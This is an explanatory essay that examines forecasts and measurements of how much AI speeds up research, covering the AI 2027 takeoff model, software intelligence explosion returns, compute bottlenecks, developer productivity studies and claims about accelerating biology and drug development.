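Forecasters have estimated multipliers for AI research in more detail than for any other field. Nearly all AI research happens on computers, so it has few of the physical bottlenecks that slow chemistry or particle physics. Faster AI research also leads to further speed-ups, because better AI systems are better at doing AI research. If this loop kept accelerating progress without any extra chips, forecasters would call it a software intelligence explosion.

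### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a company builds a superhuman coder, their imagined AI programmer, in March 2027. They estimate how long it would then take to reach three more powerful systems by improving software alone:

- The *superhuman AI researcher* does the whole job of the best human researcher, including choosing which experiments to run. Like the coder, it is much faster than people and runs in many copies.
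- The *superintelligent AI researcher* is much better than any human at AI research. If the company's best researcher is three times as good as its median one, this system is nine times as good as the best.
- *Artificial superintelligence* is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

For each gap between milestones, they estimate how many years people would need to cross it without AI help, with a fixed number of researchers and chips. They then estimate the multiplier at each end of the gap.

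| Milestone | Multiplier once reached | Years people alone would need to reach the next one | Median calendar years to the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 0.16 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

In this forecast, work that would take people more than a century without AI takes about one year with it. But the ranges are enormous. For the last gap, the 80% range for people working without AI runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

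The 4-year estimate in the top row combines several possibilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland see a 15% chance that the superhuman coder would already count as a superhuman researcher, so the gap would take no time. They see a 25% chance that people would only need to build new training tasks, which would take 1 to 4 years. They give the remaining 60% to cases where the missing skills take much more computing power to train or need a scientific advance, which would take people roughly 2 to 15 years.

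### From 19 years to less than four months

To estimate the second gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that every doubling of the total research ever done on AI software makes AI researchers better by the same factor. They suppose that the field will have done 10 years' worth of research, at the 2025 rate, by the time AI matches a company's median researcher. People would need another 5 years to get from there to the superhuman researcher, which would multiply the total by 1.5, to 15 years. The second gap is twice as large by definition, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice, from 15 years to about 34, which gives the 19 years.

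At a constant multiplier of 25, those 19 years would take about nine months. At 250, they would take less than one. The simulation raises the multiplier exponentially from one to the other. If it rises by the same factor with each year's worth of human progress, the calendar time is

T = B × (1/m₀ − 1/m₁) / ln(m₁/m₀)

where *B* is the number of years people would need, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the multipliers at the start and the end. With *B* = 19, *m₀* = 25 and *m₁* = 250, *T* is 0.30 years, which matches their median. The first half of the work takes 2.7 months and the second half only 26 days.

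The answer is sensitive to the 5-year guess. If people needed 10 years to get from the median researcher to the superhuman one, the total would double over that gap and then quadruple over the next. The 19 years would become 60, and the calendar time would rise from under four months to about eleven.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. Three of them estimated that people alone would need 11.5 years to close this gap, compared with 19 in the main forecast, and that closing it with AI's help would take a full calendar year. That implies an average multiplier of around 12, compared with 64 in the main forecast.

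### How they chose the multipliers

Nobody has observed a superhuman AI researcher, so the multiplier of 25 rests on surveys and judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods.

They first listed ways these researchers would help, such as stopping failed experiments early, and multiplied the gains together. This gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. They had used the same method to get the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5, so its failure here casts some doubt on that number too.

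Their next method starts with a company whose staff all work 30 times as fast, but with a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow their research to 60% of its present speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because companies at the frontier depend more on large experiments, and estimated 22% for a thirtyfold cut. This gives a speedup of 30 × 22%, or about 7 times. They multiplied that by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, then roughly halved the total, to 26 times, because copies of one system share the same blind spots.

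Finally, they used an earlier survey of five current or former employees of AI companies, who had imagined 30 copies of every colleague working 30 times as fast. On average, respondents estimated that AI progress as a whole would be about 5 times faster. They doubled this to count only software and multiplied by the same 2.5 for quality, which gave about 24.

The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations use the same factor of 2.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland derived that factor by asking eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the best. The increase from 25 to 250 relies on the same eight people. They thought that better choice of experiments alone would account for a factor of 3.25, and squaring that gives about 10, the size of the increase.

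### The slow company

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, argue for a large multiplier by imagining a company worse off than today's. They compare three companies that have the same total computing power to use but different workforces:

| Company | Time to do the research | Researchers | Their quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | Today's median at a leading company |
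| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | Like today's companies |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | The world's best |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Most people expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's output. He argues that if losing that much labour slows research tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up about tenfold. His best guess for AutomatedCorp is a 20-fold speedup.

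The argument is a good test of whether someone's beliefs are consistent. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly held back but AutomatedCorp would barely gain has to explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where extra labour stops helping. Greenblatt imagines aliens who are 50 times slower than people and no better than our median researchers. By the same reasoning, they could wrongly conclude that faster researchers would hardly help their own companies.

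However, the symmetry holds only for some relationships between labour and computing power. If research output is the harmonic mean of the two, as in Benjamin Jones's main example, cutting labour tenfold makes research 5.5 times slower, but raising it tenfold makes research only 1.8 times faster. Even unlimited labour would only double the rate. A company could therefore suffer badly from losing staff and still gain little from adding them.

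Greenblatt accepts that this is possible in principle but doubts that it matters much. The computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and he thinks this shows that research doesn't depend on a narrow ratio of chips to people. A reader commenting on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* replies that the largest models grew too, so the number of experiments researchers could run near the frontier did not grow as much. Another points out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher. A company suddenly given that ratio would struggle because today's methods suit today's ratio, and this part of its difficulty is not evidence about AutomatedCorp. The thought experiment is therefore a reason to take multipliers of 10 or 20 seriously, but those numbers are still guesses.

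### Why a return above 1 means acceleration

After AI first takes over research, progress can speed up or slow down. Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate both the initial multiplier and how it then changes in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought. They begin with AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. They expect software to advance 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

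Much of the difference between 8 and 25 comes from how the forecasts define AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden's are as good as the company's average employee, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's are as good as its best. Without the factor of 2.5 that Kokotajlo and Lifland include for quality, their figure would be 10 instead of 25.

What happens next depends on the returns to software research, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on the same chips. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of effort produces more than one doubling of the workforce, so the next doubling takes less time. If *r* is below 1, each takes longer than the last. In the model,

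next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

where *p* is the duplication penalty, reduced further because labour is only one of the things research needs.

To show how much *r* matters, we start with the median speed-up of 8. Davidson and Houlden, like Kokotajlo and Lifland, attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so 8 times the usual software progress with no new chips means 4 years of total progress in one year. The table sets *p* to 0.5 for illustration and ignores any limit on how good software can get.

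| *r* | Each doubling time compared with the last | Years of AI progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 68% longer | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 9% longer | 2.7 |
| 1 | the same | 4 |
| 1.2 | 6% shorter | 7.1 |
| 2 | 16% shorter | infinite within six months |

When *r* is below 1, the burst of progress fades, but it can still be large. With *r* at 0.8, the first year brings more than twice the usual progress. The bottom row cannot describe the real world, so Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling on software efficiency and make *r* fall as software approaches it.

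They estimate that *r* lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Overall, they see about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress at least 3 years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing at least 10 years into one. They also see about a 20% chance that events would move faster than the median AI 2027 forecast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumptions imply an *r* of about 4. They think Davidson's method misses some progress because it mainly measures how much less computing power newer software needs to match an old result. Some new abilities may have been impossible for older software with any amount of computing power. They compare this to Magnus Carlsen, who could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't establish how large the correction should be.

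### Whether scarce computing power limits the speed-up

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the shortage of computing power for experiments one of the strongest objections to these forecasts.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, cites estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

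Those estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which also considers what happens if computing power is scarce. It treats research as a Cobb-Douglas function in which computing power has an exponent of about two thirds. Labour has an exponent of one third, so doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips raises research input by 26%. The lower exponent cuts *r* to about a third of its previous value, putting it below 1. Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 already includes a discount for scarce computing power, but it also accounts for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous.

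The Cobb-Douglas function is itself an assumption. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. They use the elasticity of substitution, σ, and derive what a software intelligence explosion would require in each case:

- If σ is above 1, labour can largely make up for missing chips, and an explosion needs λ to exceed β.
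- If σ equals 1, an explosion needs λ times labour's exponent to exceed β.
- If σ is below 1, an explosion needs β to be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. A fixed team of people could then cause one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

They collected data on staff, wages, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of research spending rose. This suggests that the companies were substituting chips for people, and the resulting estimate of σ is 2.58.

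Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Because those models kept growing, the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if nothing else could replace them. This version gives an estimate for σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

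The study can't settle which version is right, partly because it has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on how much computing power went to research, so they assumed it was always one third of the amount used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments each company could run, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

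A large part of the dispute therefore concerns how much researchers can learn from small experiments. In the comments on the slow-company post, Greenblatt suggests that a company could aim for a smaller model, on which it could run many more tests. He estimates that using 1,000 times less computing power for training would set the company back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which fast AI researchers might soon recover. A sceptical reader asks whether anyone could have invented today's reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019. Some methods that work well on small models fail on large ones. Companies could test how much researchers can learn from small experiments by giving similar teams different amounts of computing power, as Ho and Whitfill propose.

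Long training runs could also slow the loop. Chan and colleagues note that the largest now take three months or more, almost as long as the AI 2027 forecast allows between milestones. Companies can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, but nobody knows by how much.

### Efficiency and capability

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli models the stage before full automation, when AI can do only some research tasks. He finds that AI has to learn new tasks fast enough, because the tasks left to humans hold research back. The computing power it needs per task also has to fall fast enough, because otherwise the company has to spread the same chips over more work as AI takes on new tasks.

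Tadepalli estimates separate returns for capability and efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. For capability, he uses METR's measure of the longest tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. He estimates that each doubling of that length lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people, and he gets a return of 3.45. For efficiency, he divides the yearly improvement in software efficiency by the yearly growth in research staff (0.92 / 0.86 in logarithmic units) and gets 1.07.

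He varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, and in 49% of simulations both returns exceeded 1. He cautions that the 49% depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not the probability of an explosion.

The efficiency estimate depends heavily on which measurements are included. Tadepalli pooled four, three of which lie between 0.92 and 1.17 a year, while the fourth is only 0.09. The fourth counts only improvements that help models of every size, and most past gains were much greater for large models. Used on its own, it would give a return of about 0.1, far too low for an explosion. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, so it is little help in judging the objection that Whitfill and Wu investigated, and its 49% could easily be too high. The 49% could also be too low, because the model counts AI that is much better than people at choosing research directions only as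 a gain in efficiency.

### How high the multiplier could go

In the AI 2027 scenario, the multiplier reaches 1,000,000 by 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland are very unsure of this number and say the story would be much the same if the multiplier levelled off at 1,000. They argue for a high ceiling because human researchers differ widely in ability, and the differences show no sign of narrowing at the top. They infer that minds unlike ours could probably be far better still. They also note that AI might discover things people never would, which would make the multiplier infinite in some areas and pull up any average.

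Davidson and Houlden forecast much lower speeds. They think software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient after AI takes over research, equal to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace. They expect that AI progress could average more than 10 times its recent pace over a year, but not 30 times without a fundamentally new approach to AI. Epoch AI's economic model by default caps software efficiency at 10,000 times today's level.

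These ceilings conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. At the recent pace, software alone would take 32 years to become ten quadrillion times as efficient. At a million times that pace, it would get there in 17 minutes and then stop improving. But Kokotajlo and Lifland compare AI with what unaided people could achieve at the same stage, when people might be making almost no progress. The multiplier could therefore keep rising while AI progress slowed, so even a multiplier of a million would not necessarily mean that the technology was changing quickly.

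### Revised dates and deliberate slowing

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland replaced their takeoff forecast with a new model, and added a warning that the old one relied heavily on intuition. The new model starts from an "automated coder", an AI system so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In its next update, the project moved its dates slightly earlier again. They are still more than a year after March 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives in the original scenario.

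The forecasts of rapid progress also describe what could happen if developers went as fast as they could and nobody slowed progress on purpose. Davidson and Houlden assume no pauses to understand new systems, make them safe or assess legal risks. Greenblatt likewise assumes a company going "full steam ahead without external blockers".

A deliberate six-month pause would delay every later milestone by about six months, whatever the multiplier, but a limit on the pace of progress could delay them much more. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. If such a limit held the multiplier at 5, the 19 years of human work between the superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher would take 3.8 years instead of less than four months, and the 95 years of work after that would take 19 years.

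Tadepalli's central estimate of the efficiency return is so close to 1 that, in his model, lowering it by about 6% would prevent an explosion, however fast AI learned new tasks. If the true return is nearer 2, a government would have to halve it to prevent one.

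## Software, AI research and mathematics: speed-ups measured so far

We can compare these forecasts with the speed-ups measured so far in software, AI research and mathematics. The best measurements come from software, where researchers can follow the work from a single task to a product that people use.

### Single programming tasks

In the earliest trials, every participant did the same small exercise. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a simple web server as quickly as they could, some of them with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the user types. Those with Copilot finished in 56% less time, which made them about 2.3 times as fast. But few programmers spend most of their time on such exercises, and Copilot's underlying model had probably been trained on many similar programs.

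Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) tested AI on real work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 tasks that needed doing, which took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, most programmers used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

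The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which is a speed-up factor of 0.84. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

These programmers knew their projects very well and had to meet high standards, so AI might have helped more with unfamiliar code. The result is also weak evidence about later models. The gap between the programmers' beliefs and the measured effect is likely to matter for longer, because most estimates of the speed-up in AI research come from asking people.

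METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI now cut task time by 18% (a speed-up of 1.22) for the ten programmers who had taken part in the first experiment, and by 4% (a speed-up of 1.04) for the 47 newcomers. The confidence intervals for both time reductions include zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. Some worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to correct for the missing tasks and programmers, using values deliberately chosen to be on the high side. This raised the estimated speed-up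 from 6% to 20%, still much less than in the web server exercise.

### From pull requests to finished software

Programmers usually submit finished work as a pull request, a bundle of changes that colleagues review before adding it to the shared code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

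Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold rise. Some of this rise could have come from changes that affected everyone at the company. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. The gain was about 12% when a developer first used AI and grew with further use.

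The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. Two stricter methods, which compare AI users only with people who had not yet adopted it, give average gains of 14% and 18%, but neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. They also think the company is an unusually favourable case, because it let developers spend as much as they liked on AI.

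The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request nearly doubled in size. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, because the company's total rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and AI tools came to review 84%. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, but that measure would miss code that works today and is hard to maintain.

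In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked programmers' work through to the release of software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

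| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Output with AI compared with output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

More than 17 times as much code led to only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human work. In Benjamin Jones's model of research, that corresponds to a θ of −3, which implies a much stronger bottleneck than the −1 in his main example.

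The number of releases could understate the gain if each release now contains more improvements. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. But it found no sign of a larger effect among the public. The number of new apps rose in several of the four large app marketplaces it examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

Newer tools have helped more at every stage. Autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10%, compared with 30% for all three generations of tools together. The measurements apply only to particular tools at a particular time, so forecasters can't assume the speed-up will stay at 1.3.

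### Why the share of work AI does is not a multiplier

The share of code that AI writes, which AI companies often report, can be a poor measure of how much AI speeds up programming. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code in more than 30 million contributions from 160,000 programmers. They estimate that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States but raised programmers' output by only 3.6%. According to Utrecht University's summary of the research, *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, less experienced programmers used AI the most, but experienced ones got the gains.

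At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by the end, and the main estimate of the gain was 1.46 times.

Suppose a researcher does ten jobs a week, and she gets an AI system that does 30 more that nobody would have bothered with before. AI now does 75% of the jobs, but she achieves hardly anything more of value. Suppose instead that AI takes over one of the original ten jobs, which used to fill half her week. AI then does only 10% of the jobs, but she can get twice as much done.

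We can calculate a speed-up from AI's share of the work only if that share is measured by the time the work took before AI. If AI did 29% of the work, measured this way, instantly and without supervision, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.41. The measured gain of 3.6% is much smaller, perhaps because the functions AI wrote were quick to write by hand, or because programmers spent the time they saved instructing the AI and checking its code.

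### Inside AI companies

No trial comparable to METR's covers a whole AI company, so researchers rely on surveys and on figures companies publish about themselves. In a survey that the *AI 2027* forecasters began in late 2024, four researchers at leading AI companies estimated that AI sped up company-wide algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.2. The forecasters suspected that even this was too high, because people easily forget how much progress depends on chips as well as labour.

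METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast, but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. In answer to one version of the value question, respondents estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027.

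There are good reasons to discount these answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see public results for only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the value of their work.

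Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added in May 2026. The typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce 4 times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

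Even if staff produced 4 times as much, AI research would have sped up by less than that. In Ho and Whitfill's version of the research equation, labour has an exponent of one third, so a fourfold rise in labour raises research input 1.6-fold. Human review also limits how much of the extra code Anthropic can use. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company has called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

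In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, according to ratings Anthropic made with its own models. The company has also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. These results are compatible, because even if the 26% were a share of the time people used to spend, and Claude's part now took no time, the work would be only 1.35 times as fast.

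Improvement in the AI systems themselves is another possible measure of acceleration. Anthropic points out that the length of task they can complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven months previously, which makes progress on this measure about 1.75 times as fast. But companies also adopted new training methods for reasoning and used more computing power during this period, so we can't credit the whole increase to AI's help with research.

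### What AI can do in research

AI does best on experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such improvements to come in spurts, because some parts of the software will soon be close to their limits. Code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed.

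Anthropic has also given Claude a more open problem, whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two people worked on it for about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's results and the best possible ones. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing and 800 hours of work in total, roughly ten times the hours the two people worked. People still chose the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

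Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models to suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. Since Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the company's researchers.

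An independent test by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, was less encouraging. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both cases studied. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail, but they show that an agent can complete every step of a project without producing research that experts accept.

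### Whether the gains feed on themselves

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI's help with research could now sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that this would require each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Based on the gains AI engineers report, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

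Suppose a company hires more people and buys more chips, and the extra research makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient. In the model, this adds about 7 points to the index. At 9% a point, the better AI raises research effort about 1.9-fold, which eventually raises the algorithms' efficiency by the same factor. The next round raises it about 1.5-fold, and the gains then fade. In total, the algorithms become about 14 times as efficient. At 15% a point, each round would be as large as the one before.

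So even a loop too weak to sustain itself can add a lot to progress. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop has been getting stronger.

The 15% threshold is itself uncertain. It assumes that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year while research effort also triples. One cited estimate is that they become 10 times as efficient each year. With the same growth in effort, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the estimated 9% would already exceed it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If this means total research effort is growing much faster than assumed, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold is higher. The companies could narrow the range considerably by publishing how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI.

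A self-sustaining loop might also speed up only some kinds of work. AI could become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, without becoming equally useful in the rest of the economy.

### Mathematics

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

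A Lean proof removes most doubt about whether the reasoning is correct. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, and decide whether the result is new and worth having. For manuscripts without Lean proofs, they must also check the reasoning. If each manuscript took two weeks to assess, one specialist would need about 28 years to assess all 722.

The number of manuscripts is also OpenAI's own figure and, like a count of pull requests, it measures output. To turn it into a multiplier, we would need to know how long mathematicians would have taken to reach the same results without AI. The age of a problem is a poor guide to this, because mathematicians may have tried hundreds of times to answer a question that has been open for 50 years, or only two of them may have looked at it briefly.

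A better measure would be how often other mathematicians use the results. A new theorem speeds up the field if it lets them prove things they had been stuck on. But if nobody builds on most of the manuscripts, mathematics could produce many times as many theorems a year and advance only a little faster.

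## Biology and medicine: the claim of 50 to 100 years in 5 to 10

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei predicted that AI would bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, a multiplier of about 10, even though testing a drug in people takes years. The 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" exists, which he thought could happen as early as 2026. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies, and can direct experiments by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do.

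Amodei has since said more about when this AI will arrive than about how much it will speed up medicine. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines 50 million such geniuses appearing in about 2027. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that AI could soon bring "profound progress" against ancient diseases (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026), a much vaguer claim than a century of progress in a decade.

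### Why Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up

Economists ask how much one more worker or machine would add to output. Amodei asks the same about intelligence and calls the answer the "marginal returns to intelligence". In Jones's formal version, a 1% improvement in machines speeds up research by 1% multiplied by machines' share of research spending.

Amodei lists several limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the physical world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. In biology, cells can take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and human studies often take years. Biologists have plenty of data, but little of it isolates the effect they want to study. He expects AI to get around some of these limits over time, for instance by finding a cell test that can replace an animal experiment.

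His figure of 10 comes from the history of discovery. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. An example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. He thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because:

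- A small number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck.
- Many could have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see its use in gene editing.
- Successful projects often had little money or attention.
- Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

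This evidence is suggestive but has other explanations. The same people may keep succeeding because an early discovery brings them money and good students. The 25-year wait for CRISPR was also partly due to biologists needing to sequence enough viral genomes before they could match its sequences to viruses. Crawford's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* gives examples of discovery by trial and error, such as Selman Waksman's screening of more than ten thousand strains of microbes to find streptomycin and other antibiotics. For discoveries like these, faster testing may help more than greater ingenuity.

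Amodei's estimate of a tenfold speedup also assumes that most other progress in biology follows from major discoveries. If major discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as often, while everything else continues at its current pace, total progress is only 5.5 times as fast.

He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both imply a multiplier of at least 100, but the longer period leaves time to learn from experiments. If a round of experiments takes at least a year, researchers can fit up to ten rounds into a decade, with thousands of projects running in parallel in each. In one year they would have time for one round at most, so they would have to get almost everything right the first time.

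### How long drugs take and how often they fail

Steven Paul and colleagues (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*, published a widely used set of industry averages for new drugs:

| Stage | Years | Candidates that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding molecules that act on the target | 1.0 | 80% |
| Turning them into promising drugs | 1.5 | 75% |
| Refining the best ones | 2.0 | 85% |
| Preclinical tests, including in animals | 1.0 | 69% |
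| Phase I, mainly for safety | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase II, the first real test of whether the drug works | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase III, a larger test against a placebo or existing treatment | 2.5 | 70% |
| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 | 91% |

Developing a drug takes a total of 13.5 years, counted from when researchers choose a target, usually a protein they think contributes to the disease. Finding out that the protein matters can take decades more. Only about 12% of the drugs that enter Phase I reach the market.

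The industry has also had to spend much more on each new drug. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012) that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They named this Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. Scannell and other colleagues later found that the decline had stopped around 2010.

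The no-AI baseline depends on which of these trends continues. If the old decline resumed and spending stayed constant, all future approvals would add up to only about 13 years' worth at today's rate. If productivity stayed level, the next 50 years would bring 50 years' worth. Amodei doesn't specify which trend he assumes in his comparison with the progress people would make in the 21st century.

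### Speeding up discovery and leaving trials alone

The first three stages take 4.5 years. If AI makes them ten times faster, they take about 5 months, and the drug reaches patients after 9.45 years instead of 13.5. The whole process is then 1.43 times as fast, and it would be only 1.5 times as fast even if the first three stages took no time.

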